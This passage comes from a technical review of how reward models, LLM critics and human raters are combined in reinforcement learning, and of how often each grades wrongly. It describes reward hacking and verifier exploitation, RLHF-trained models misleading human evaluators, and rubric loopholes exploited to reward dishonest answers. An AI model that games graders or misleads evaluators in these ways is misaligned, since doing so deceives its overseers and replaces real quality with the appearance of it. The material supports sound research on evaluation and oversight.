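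This rule limits how far a high score from one grader can offset a low score from the other. Wang and colleagues compare an answer that beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two properties with one that beats it 45% of the time on the first and 99% on the second. Both answers have the same total raw Bradley–Terry score. After the transform, the balanced answer gets about 1.8 times the boost in probability that the other answer gets.

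The transform also gives diminishing returns. With raw scores and β = 1, an answer with a 99.9% chance of beating the reference gets ten times the probability boost of an answer with a 99% chance. With transformed scores, the factor is 1.01. That seems much more reasonable, because a learned reward model probably can't tell two such answers apart.

Wang and colleagues combine two reward models. To include a critic, a developer would first have to convert its score into a probability, because an answer that meets 80% of a rubric's weight doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of being good. If we still treat the critic's scores as probabilities and set the reward model's reference at 0.8, A, B and C get joint probabilities of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.33, so B wins. With the reference at −1, C wins, because all three are now probably good enough by the reward model's scores and the critic's scores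 determine the winner. The reference therefore affects how much each grader counts, as weights do in a sum. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues suggest setting it separately for each prompt, at a score that about 15% of the starting model's answers exceed.

| Rule | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.55 | A |
| Sum, weight 0.8 on the critic | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.82 | C |
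| Gate at critic 0.5, then reward model | fails | 0.80 | 0.10 | B |
| Log-sigmoid, reference 0.8 | −1.61 | −0.92 | −1.10 | B |

### Normalising before or after adding

A developer with two graders can add their scores and then apply GRPO's normalisation, or normalise each grader's scores and then add them. In our example, adding first gives A, B and C advantages of +1.02, +0.34 and −1.36, while normalising first gives −0.13, +0.34 and −0.21. With the same answers, graders and equal weights, training pushes A's probability up strongly in the first case and slightly down in the second.

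The difference comes from the spread of the scores. The reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.57 and the critic's 0.29, so a plain sum gives the reward model about twice as much influence. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. When rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between each reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the summed reward. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Normalising each reward separately before summing makes both correlations 0.71.

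One run trained a model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for readability and another for accuracy. The readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores. The model began to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters, which earned a readability score of 0.99.

Adding the rewards before normalising them also loses information. Liu and colleagues consider two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards. If the first answer earns nothing, GRPO gives the same pair of advantages whether the second earns one reward or both. With separate normalisation, the advantages are twice as large when it earns both. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that adding first makes different trade-offs between rewards indistinguishable if they have the same total. Separate normalisation doesn't recover all of this information. If three answers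 earn 1, 1 and 0 from one reward and 0, 0 and 1 from the other, the normalised scores are opposites and cancel when weighted equally, although Liu and colleagues say their method would give non-zero advantages in this example.

Normalising each grader's scores separately is a problem when one grader can barely distinguish the answers, because its tiny and possibly random differences then get as much influence as a clear preference from the other grader. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) also points out that separate normalisation still weights rewards implicitly, and that conflicting rewards can still pull the update in opposite directions.

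### When two graders are better than one

Assume that both graders use the same scale and that each score is the answer's true quality plus an error. The errors average zero, each has variance s², and the correlation between them is p. If we average the two scores, the variance of the remaining error is:

(s² + s² + 2ps²) / 4 = s²(1 + p) / 2

If the two graders' errors are independent, their correlation p is 0 and averaging the grades halves the error variance. At p = 0.8, averaging removes only a tenth of the variance, and at p = 1 it removes none. With K graders whose errors each have variance s² and pairwise correlation p, the variance of the average is s²[p + (1 − p)/K], which never falls below ps² however many graders there are.

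Averaging two graders' scores does not reduce a bias they share. If each overrates long answers by half a point, so does their average. Opposite biases cancel, so a critic with a rubric that penalises padding could offset a reward model that overrates it. Offsetting a bias is a better reason to mix human and critic feedback than adding a grader, but it requires the developer to know the bias and write a criterion against it.

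Adding a worse grader can also make the combined grade less accurate. Suppose the second grader's errors have a standard deviation k times the first's, and the correlation between their errors is p. Averaging the two grades equally beats using the first grader alone only if k is less than √(p² + 3) − p. That limit is 1.73 for independent errors, but only 1.11 at p = 0.8. Choosing better weights helps until k reaches 1/p, or 1.25 at p = 0.8, where the best weight for the second grader is zero.

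### Picking the best of sixteen answers

Training favours answers with high scores, and a score can be high because of quality or because of error. Suppose a policy writes sixteen answers, and both true quality and each grader's error are normally distributed with variance 1. The highest of sixteen standard normal values averages 1.77. If the error left in the score has variance v, choosing the highest-scoring answer gives:

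true gain = 1.77 / √(1 + v)

rise in score = 1.77 × √(1 + v)

| Graders | Remaining error variance | Rise in score | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.0 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Two, errors correlated at 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.43 | 1.28 |
| Two, independent errors | 0.5 | 2.16 | 1.44 |
| A perfect grader | 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

With one grader, half of the rise in score is error. Adding a second, independent grader makes the score rise less and the true quality rise more, so a higher training reward isn't evidence of a better grader. If the graders' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the second grader adds only 0.03 to the true gain. Even an unlimited number of such graders would give a true gain of only 1.32, less than two independent graders would.

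Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gives a similar result. If quality and error are normally distributed, a policy that follows Zeng and colleagues' exact solution gains √(2d / (1 + v)) in true quality after moving a KL distance of d. The errors reduce the gain by the same factor as when choosing from sixteen answers.

True quality never falls in this model, no matter how strong the optimization. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers with one grader gives a true gain of 2.29. The decline that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed must come from something the model leaves out, perhaps errors with extreme values or errors that depend on quality.

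### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when a grader's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model in KL distance. The policy can do this without improving its answers, by very occasionally producing one that the grader hugely overrates.

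For example, suppose the probability of an error larger than t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that raises that rate to once in a thousand adds more than a point to its average score, but moves a KL distance of only about 0.013. If errors are normal with variance 1, adding one point through error alone requires a KL distance of at least 0.5. With heavy tails, a policy can add that point with an arbitrarily small KL distance by using rarer and larger errors.

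Averaging two independent graders doesn't remove heavy tails. In the same example, the average's error exceeds a large t about a quarter as often as a single grader's does, but the tail has the same shape. Adding a critic's score between 0 and 1 to an unbounded reward-model score doesn't help either, because the sum is still unbounded. The log-sigmoid transform helps because it keeps the score from exceeding zero. Kwa and colleagues agree that bounded rewards prevent this kind of failure, but warn that they can cause another if the true stakes are unbounded. For example, a trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

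Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails in their scores, though one model gave an ambiguous result on random text. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence in 1% of answers would have raised average reward by only 0.026 while moving the policy a KL distance of 13.35. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

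Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality keeps increasing as the KL penalty weakens if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. Without independence, this result can fail. In their counterexample, the grader is right on average at every level of quality, but makes errors only on middling answers, those within one standard deviation of the mean. If these errors are large enough, nearly all of the very highest scores go to middling answers. Kwa and colleagues say that the average quality of the top-scoring answers approaches zero, but with the normal errors they specify, it approaches one standard deviation above the mean. In either case, quality stops improving while the score keeps rising. They think this kind of dependence best explains the over-optimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw, although heavy-tailed reward models are another possibility.

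### Random errors and exploitable ones

For pass-or-fail graders, the simplest theory treats errors as random. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) subtracts the probability that a grader accepts a wrong answer from the probability that it accepts a right one. Training increases accuracy if the difference is positive and reduces it if the difference is negative. If the difference is zero, accuracy drifts. The size of the difference affects how fast the policy learns but not its final accuracy.

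Some experimental evidence supports this tolerance for random mistakes. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best unit-test score during training was 0.892 when the grader randomly misjudged 5% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones, and 0.869 when it misjudged 30% of each. The best score was still 0.781 at 50%, where the grader's verdicts are no better than chance, so much of the score probably reflects what the model could already do. All runs used the same random seed, so small differences between them are unreliable.

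Real graders make more systematic mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that language-model judges tend to accept wrong answers, while rule-based checkers tend to reject right ones. How a developer combines two graders determines which mistake becomes more common. Suppose each grader independently accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If both must accept an answer, 81% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones pass. If either is enough, 99% of right answers and 19% of wrong ones pass. The difference between the two pass rates is 80 percentage points under both rules, the same as for one grader, so the random-error theory gives no reason to prefer either rule. But if the policy can learn which wrong answers pass, it is much safer to require both graders to accept.

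Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a policy that can learn this. They assume a fixed grader that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones, which they call hacks. The reward is the acceptance rate, a, and h is the share of accepted answers that are hacks, so the policy is correct at a rate of a(1 − h). Reward rises while correctness falls whenever:

a × (growth rate of h) > (1 − h) × (growth rate of a)

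For example, if the grader accepts 50% of answers and 20% of those are hacks, 40% of all answers are correct. If training raises acceptance to 80% and the share of hacks among accepted answers to 60%, only 32% of all answers are correct, though the reward has risen by more than half.

Moya and colleagues identify two causes of growth in the hacked share. First, the more hacks there are among accepted answers, the more they contribute to each update, which tends to produce still more hacks. Second, a change that favors right answers over rejected ones can also favor hacks over right answers. For instance, learning to write complete, confident solutions could increase right answers, but increase solutions that only look complete even more. This second effect can also work in the opposite direction and prevent hacking. In a simple simulation, correctness kept improving when hacks began as 10%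 of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they began as 30%, and fell throughout when they began as 50%.

The same paper proves that nobody can detect hacks from the training logs alone. Two worlds can have the same grader, even though every accepted answer is right in one and some are wrong in the other. The policy gets the same rewards in both, so the answers, scores and updates follow the same distribution. Analyzing the logs therefore can't distinguish the two worlds, and a correction based only on the logs can't guarantee fewer hacks without risking the loss of right answers.

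Adding a second grader partly avoids this result. If a reward model and a critic disagree about an answer, at least one is wrong, and a developer can ask a person to check it. When both wrongly approve an answer, the proof applies to the pair just as it does to a single grader. Only outside information, such as a reference reward or an audit by people, can reveal those errors.

Moya and colleagues tested audits on a small language model that had to replace digits according to rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After ordinary GRPO training, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer for true correctness during training and penalizing the hacks raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%. Auditing a random quarter of accepted answers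 raised it to 95.2%. The task made hacking unusually easy because the hint supplied the hack, and the audits were always right, whereas human reviewers make mistakes.

### Assumptions that real training breaks

The value of p depends on which answers the two graders score, though the calculations treat it as fixed. A developer usually estimates it on ordinary answers, and training then moves the policy towards unusual ones. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that makes both graders overrate it by four points, and that their other errors are independent with variance 1. The measured correlation would be about 0.02, which looks excellent. But with β = 0.5, the KL-penalised solution for the average score multiplies the odds of the trick by about 3,000, so about 75% of the policy's answers use it. With a weaker penalty or none, the share would be even higher.

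The two graders' errors are also unlikely to be independent. A reward model and a critic may be trained from the same base model, and the people who write the rubric may share the raters' preference for confident, well-formatted answers. Wang and colleagues' assumption that judgements are independent fails for the same reason. If a fluent style misleads both graders, multiplying their probabilities overstates how much the second grader adds.

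Moya and colleagues' equations also assume that the graders are fixed. Moonshot retrains its critic during training, so the set of accepted errors changes as the policy learns, which can close a loophole or open a new one. The equations don't cover graders that reject right answers, as Tao and colleagues' checkers often did. They also assume smooth, exact updates, whereas real training takes finite steps based on small samples, so a rare hack may never appear in a batch or may appear often enough to spread.

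## How often people, critics and people helped by critics judge wrongly

Whether a reward model and a critic can correct each other depends on how often each is wrong and whether they are wrong about the same answers. Researchers can study both questions by having people or language models grade answers of known quality and counting the mistakes. This doesn't require training a policy on the grader's scores.

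### How far raters agree

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recruited 50 people online to compare pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of preference data from Anthropic. The participants' choices matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with its annotators 63% of the time.

A simple model can estimate raters' error rate from how often they agree. Suppose every pair has a better answer, and two raters each find it independently with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². Under this model, 63% agreement means that each rater is right about 75% of the time, and 56.1% agreement means about 67%, so between a quarter and a third of labels would be wrong.

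In some pairs of answers, neither is better. Wu cites research in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples, for systematic reasons rather than at random. One rater may want a short answer and another a thorough one without either being mistaken, but a reward model still gives each answer a single score.

Wu's main experiment tested whether people know which answer they chose. After each comparison, participants saw the answer they had chosen and were asked to justify it. On four comparisons per person, they saw the rejected answer instead. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had picked an explanation of the name "morning star" that involved the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which described Lucifer itself as a planet, the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

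The experiment suggests that a rater's explanation is weak evidence of why they chose an answer, so developers should be careful about turning such explanations into rubric criteria. It doesn't show that 91% of labels are arbitrary, because nobody swaps the answers in ordinary labelling, and these participants couldn't see the two answers side by side when they wrote their justifications. Wu also cites an older experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned its position.

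### The pull of confident, agreeable and long answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or flattering to the user's views. The evidence that people favor answers that agree with the user comes partly from the same Anthropic data that Wu used. Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026).

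*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how this preference can reach the policy. Suppose a user asks why the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and raters prefer an answer that explains why to one that corrects the user. After enough such comparisons, a reward model can learn the rule that "agreement is good", and the policy can then learn it from the reward model.

Training can raise a model's ratings while making its answers more misleading. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that evaluators gave the top mark to more than 80% of a model's answers after RLHF, an increase of 48%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the same training increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with statements that are literally true). A developer who looked only at the ratings would have missed this. RLHF also changed much else about the answers,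 so the result doesn't show that evaluators liked the misleading passages themselves.

### Wrong answers that evaluators approve

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch. They used tasks with known solutions, so they could compare each human verdict with the truth.

In the reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program, and they could run it and write their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

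For the reading task, Wen and colleagues ran RLHF twice, once with a reward model built for the task and once with a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena). For the programming task, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

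| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after RLHF, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators used the full three minutes on answers to reading questions from both models and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF, so laziness doesn't explain the higher approval. After RLHF, the answers to reading questions backed wrong choices with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test that the evaluators wrote.

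Evaluators also shared many of their mistakes. In the programming task, their verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with the full test results. If their mistakes had been independent, the correlation between two evaluators would have been only about 0.24, the square of 0.49. Adding more evaluators of the same kind would therefore help less than it would if their mistakes were independent. They were probably all relying on similar simple tests.

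*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, has since cast doubt on the training half of the study. It found that the study's code cut each story to a few hundred tokens, although the passages average about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check whether the argument was true.

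Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with complete stories, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. When they put the shortened stories back and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original pattern. In the programming task, they found that the code truncated about a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read.

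This replication covers one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation. It seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, though Chandna and colleagues still consider the risk plausible. It casts much less doubt on the study's measurements of human error, because the evaluators could see the passage and the answers regardless of any flaws in the training. Even before RLHF, they misjudged more than 40% of the reading answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

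### Why label errors are hard to see in a reward model

A reward model fitted to many raters' choices might average out their mistakes. To test how much error such a model can tolerate, Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of the HH-RLHF comparisons and fitted reward models to the altered data. These swaps added to any mistakes already in the data.

Swapping 10% of labels lowered the smaller reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, but other measures changed much more. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when Wu swapped 16% of labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one. A uniformly smaller gap would do little harm under GRPO, which divides by the spread of the scores, but the reward model also reversed its preference on 11% of pairs when 10% of labels were swapped.

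Wu then swapped 30% of the labels, which reversed 23% of the small model's preferences when the swaps were on the clearest pairs and 40% when they were on the pairs that were hardest to judge. Raters presumably make most of their mistakes on hard pairs, so real errors may do more damage than the same number of random ones.

In a further test, reward models chose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. A model fitted to data with half the labels swapped, which leaves pure noise, chose no better than chance. Its own score for the chosen answer still rose with the number of answers, because adding answers can't lower the highest score. Its scores also had a correlation of 0.39 with answer length, compared with 0.16 for a model fitted to the original labels. Wu's reference reward was the model with no swapped labels, so the test measures agreement with that model rather than with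 people.

### How critics go wrong

Critics have trouble judging answers to questions that they can't answer themselves. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine language models marked written answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. One critic, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which can be marked exactly, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the critic had passed far too many answers from both and ranked the weaker model higher.

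Developers already knew that critics tend to favour their own writing. Goel and colleagues found that critics also favour other models that make similar mistakes. Even after controlling for accuracy, critics gave higher marks to models whose answers were more like their own. This correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine critics and tended to be weaker for the larger ones. Using a critic from another company therefore reduces self-preference only if the two models tend to make different mistakes.

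Kim, Garg and colleagues show how shared mistakes produce this generosity in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They used one model's answers as the marking key for others. Suppose the marker gets 80% of questions right, the model being marked gets 60% right, and both miss the same 15% of questions. Both are then right on 55% of questions. If they also give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, the marker marks another 9% as correct, for a total of 64%. If they matched on only a third of those questions, the total would be 60%, which is the model's true score. Kim and colleagues found that markers regularly overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones, because a marker marks right answers as wrong on questions it missed itself.

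A reference answer prevents many of a critic's wrong judgments, which is probably one reason Alibaba gives its Qwen3 critic one when it can. But few reference answers exist for essays or advice.

Critics can also abandon sound verdicts under pressure. Wu had fifteen models from eight providers compare two answers and explain their choice. Wu then either calmly told the model that it had chosen the other answer, or stated its choice correctly but pushed it to change its mind. Nine models almost always corrected the false claim, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Explicit pressure succeeded far more often, at a median rate of 91.4% across the thirteen models that Wu could compare cleanly.

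When Wu removed the explanation from the first turn and left only the choice, the share of false attributions that DeepSeek-R1 accepted rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still corrected nearly all of them. A critic in a training loop normally gives its verdict once, and nobody argues with it. The worrying case is an answer that includes an argument for its own quality, such as a closing paragraph on how well it meets the criteria. Moonshot wrote a rubric for Kimi K2 against this.

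Goel and colleagues cite studies in which critics favoured longer texts or options in certain positions, and note that human annotators sometimes do the same. Order matters only when a critic compares answers, which is why DeepSeek shuffled the answers in each pair. Length can still matter when a critic grades one answer at a time against a rubric, because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion.

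### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Different language models often make the same errors. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

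Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. A Google model and a Writer model gave matching wrong answers 99.87% of the time, though they have no publicly stated connection.

Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so Goel and colleagues built a measure that corrects for this, which they call CAPA:

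κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option. Chance agreement is what independent models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are each right 70% of the time on four-option questions would agree by chance on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3, or 52% of them. κ is the agreement above chance divided by the most it could be. If the two models actually agree on 76% of questions, κ is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. Among 130 models, κ between models from different developers rose with accuracy. Stronger critics will make fewer mistakes, but if this trend continues, another model will be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

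Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from grading a letter. The task closest to ordinary grading in these studies had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues compared the ratings with their own. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. With that correlation, averaging the ratings of two equally good graders removes only about 18% of the error variance, compared with 50% if their errors were independent. The true correlation is probably lower, because any mistake in the human rating counts as an error for both models.

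Both studies compare general-purpose language models with one another, but for RL*F the more important comparison is between a critic and a reward model fitted to human choices. Goel and colleagues offer some evidence that differences between models are valuable. They had small models label data for training larger ones, and the larger models improved most on tasks where the small and large models had made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, and −0.35 after they controlled for the gap in accuracy.

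### Rubrics for questions with no honest answer

The mistakes described so far were in applying a standard, but the standard itself can also be wrong, especially when a language model wrote it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 169 tasks that demand a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. Some have a false premise, some ask for a complete list that nobody could compile, and some rely on sources that contradict each other. To answer honestly, a model has to explain why it can't give the user what they want.

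One task asks for a single definite probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence includes no trials of preventing infection and gives no such probability. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", reasoning that no trials means no chance of working. The rubric also deducted marks for hedging. An answer that asserted 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

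In each test, a model writes a rubric from the question and evidence. A second model, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as high as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 grades that answer and a prepared honest one. Opus 5 then checks the answer written to score high against a certificate, which lists what an honest answer must and mustn't claim. The model that wrote the rubric never sees the certificate. The rubric fails if the answer is dishonest but scores at least as well as the honest one.

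On the 150 tasks that all eleven rubric-writing models attempted, failure rates ranged from 8% for Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 harder tasks, they ranged from 36% to 98%. The harder set overstates how often rubrics fail in general, because Qin and colleagues chose tasks that at least two of three reference models had already failed. Rubrics based on the certificates never failed on those 45 tasks, partly because the final check uses the same certificates.

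Asking for better rubrics helped only a little. When Qin and colleagues added an instruction to reward faithful handling of the evidence, the failure rate on the hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only the last change was statistically significant, and only before correcting for multiple comparisons. Whether a rubric failed also depended partly on chance. Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, and on 27 of them some rubrics failed while others didn't. Writing several rubrics per prompt, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.5, might therefore catch failures that a single draft would miss.

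The absolute rates depend heavily on which model does the final check. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, answers and scores fixed and changed only the checker. Opus 5 found 15 failures, Gemini 3.8 Flash found 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol found 34. The other two models also found all 15 that Opus 5 found, but the checkers shared the same certificates, and an audit found gaps in some of those certificates. A human check of 40 verdicts agreed with the original checker on 38, so the lower figures aren't obviously wrong. Still, changing the checker can double the failure rate, so these rates are better for comparing rubric writers than for estimating how often they fail.

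The attacking model also reads the rubric, which a policy in training normally can't do. A policy would have to find the same loophole by trial and error, with far more attempts. The tasks are unusual as well, although users do ask for certainty that the evidence can't support, particularly about medicine.

### People working with a critic

A developer can also use a critic to help people grade instead of replacing them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes one such critic, OpenAI's CriticGPT. It reads a question and a model's answer, quotes the parts it flags as problems, and explains why it flagged each one, but doesn't give a score.

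To get training data with known faults, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to record each one. OpenAI asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. Contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Their rankings were more consistent because they knew where the bug was. OpenAI fitted a reward model to the rankings and used it to train a model from the GPT-4 family. Versions trained without inserted bugs did much worse.

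CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but only 63% of the time on natural bugs from ChatGPT's answers. The test on natural bugs favored people because it included only bugs that a person had already caught. It left out the natural bugs that people miss, where a critic would be most useful.

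McAleese and colleagues ran their critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially, compared with 6% when a second contractor reviewed flawless-rated answers without a critique. Some of the difference may come from critiques that persuaded contractors of problems that didn't exist.

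Critics do invent faults. CriticGPT reported imaginary bugs and trivial complaints much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. The critics that found more real bugs also tended to invent more, much as a smoke alarm that never misses a fire will also go off for toast. To control the balance, OpenAI generated 28 partial and complete critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest value of:

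reward-model score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

A larger bonus selects longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more false ones. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which bonus size would give the best training data.

In the team condition, a contractor started with CriticGPT's comments and could edit, delete or add to them. Teams wrote more complete critiques than people working alone. Their critiques were as complete as the critic's own, with fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. Contractors often kept comments as they were or deleted them, and less often added their own. So they were mostly filtering the critic's output, and would usually have missed any bug it missed. Earlier studies that McAleese and colleagues cite found a larger benefit on exam and reading questions, where teams beat both people and models working alone.

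Better reviews should lead to better preference data, but McAleese and colleagues didn't test this by training a policy on the teams' judgements. They warn that a critic could replace some human biases with new and more consistent ones. Consistent errors could harm a reward model more than scattered ones because they don't average out.

### Where each grader does better

A critic is a better first reader than a person for finding faults in code. McAleese and colleagues attribute most of the contractors' disadvantage to three causes, in order of importance: contractors wrote fewer comments, they had gaps in their knowledge (for instance, of particular software libraries), and some bugs were difficult to find. A critic can check every answer closely, and its training data covers most popular libraries. People are better at rejecting the critic's false alarms, which is easier than finding a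 bug unaided, so a developer with limited reviewing time should spend it on the answers the critic flags. Reviewing a random sample of the rest would show what the critic misses.

People can judge more accurately than the hurried evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study did. The correct answers to the study's reading questions came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. When an answer depends on a long document, a few careful judgements may therefore be more useful than many quick ones, especially as a reference for checking the critic.

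Critics and hurried raters are both unreliable when an answer sounds right and they don't know the truth. Someone has to give them a reference answer or a list of what the evidence does and doesn't support. People can judge tone, humour and whether an explanation is pleasant to read better than any critic can, because their reactions are what the developer is trying to predict. It is still difficult to choose whose reactions to count.

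## Experiments that compare and mix human and critic feedback

A grader that makes few mistakes on a fixed set of answers can still be a poor one to train on, because training changes the answers. Researchers therefore train copies of the same policy on different graders and compare which feedback produces the better policy. If a language model judges the comparison, it may favor the same kinds of answers as the critic used in training and rate critic-trained policies too highly.

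### Replacing human labels with a model's labels

In the best-known comparison, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google trained a small PaLM 2 model on summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task, people labelled one set of comparisons and the largest PaLM 2 model labelled another. The researchers fitted a reward model to each set and trained a copy of the policy on each reward model. The labelling model tended to favour answers in one position, so they queried it twice per pair, swapping the order of the answers, and averaged the results.

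People judged the finished policies. For summaries and helpful dialogue, the table gives the share of comparisons in which they preferred the trained policy to the supervised model it started from. For harmless dialogue, it gives the share of answers they considered harmless.

| Task | Starting model | Trained on human labels | Trained on model labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, preferred to the starting model | – | 73% | 71% |
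| Helpful dialogue, preferred to the starting model | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue, answers judged harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

When the judges compared the two trained policies directly, they preferred the one trained on model labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, which is no real difference. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) says that RLAIF can match or even surpass RLHF, but among these three tasks, only harmless dialogue supports "surpass". The human labels for both dialogue tasks came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, and the participants in Wu's study matched those labels only 56% of the time, so the PaLM model had to equal noisy labels rather than careful human judgement.

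Lee and colleagues also found that the labelling model doesn't have to be larger than the policy. When the two were the same size, judges still preferred the trained policy's summaries to those of the starting model 68% of the time. A policy improved even when its own starting checkpoint supplied the labels.

Another variant, direct-RLAIF, has no fitted reward model. During reinforcement learning, a language model rates each answer from 1 to 10, and the program averages the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. Judges preferred direct-RLAIF's summaries 60% of the time over those from the same-size version with a fitted reward model. This variant is the closest to RL*F. Its advantage probably comes from avoiding a fitted reward model's approximation errors, which tend to grow as the policy's answers move away from those the reward model was fitted to.

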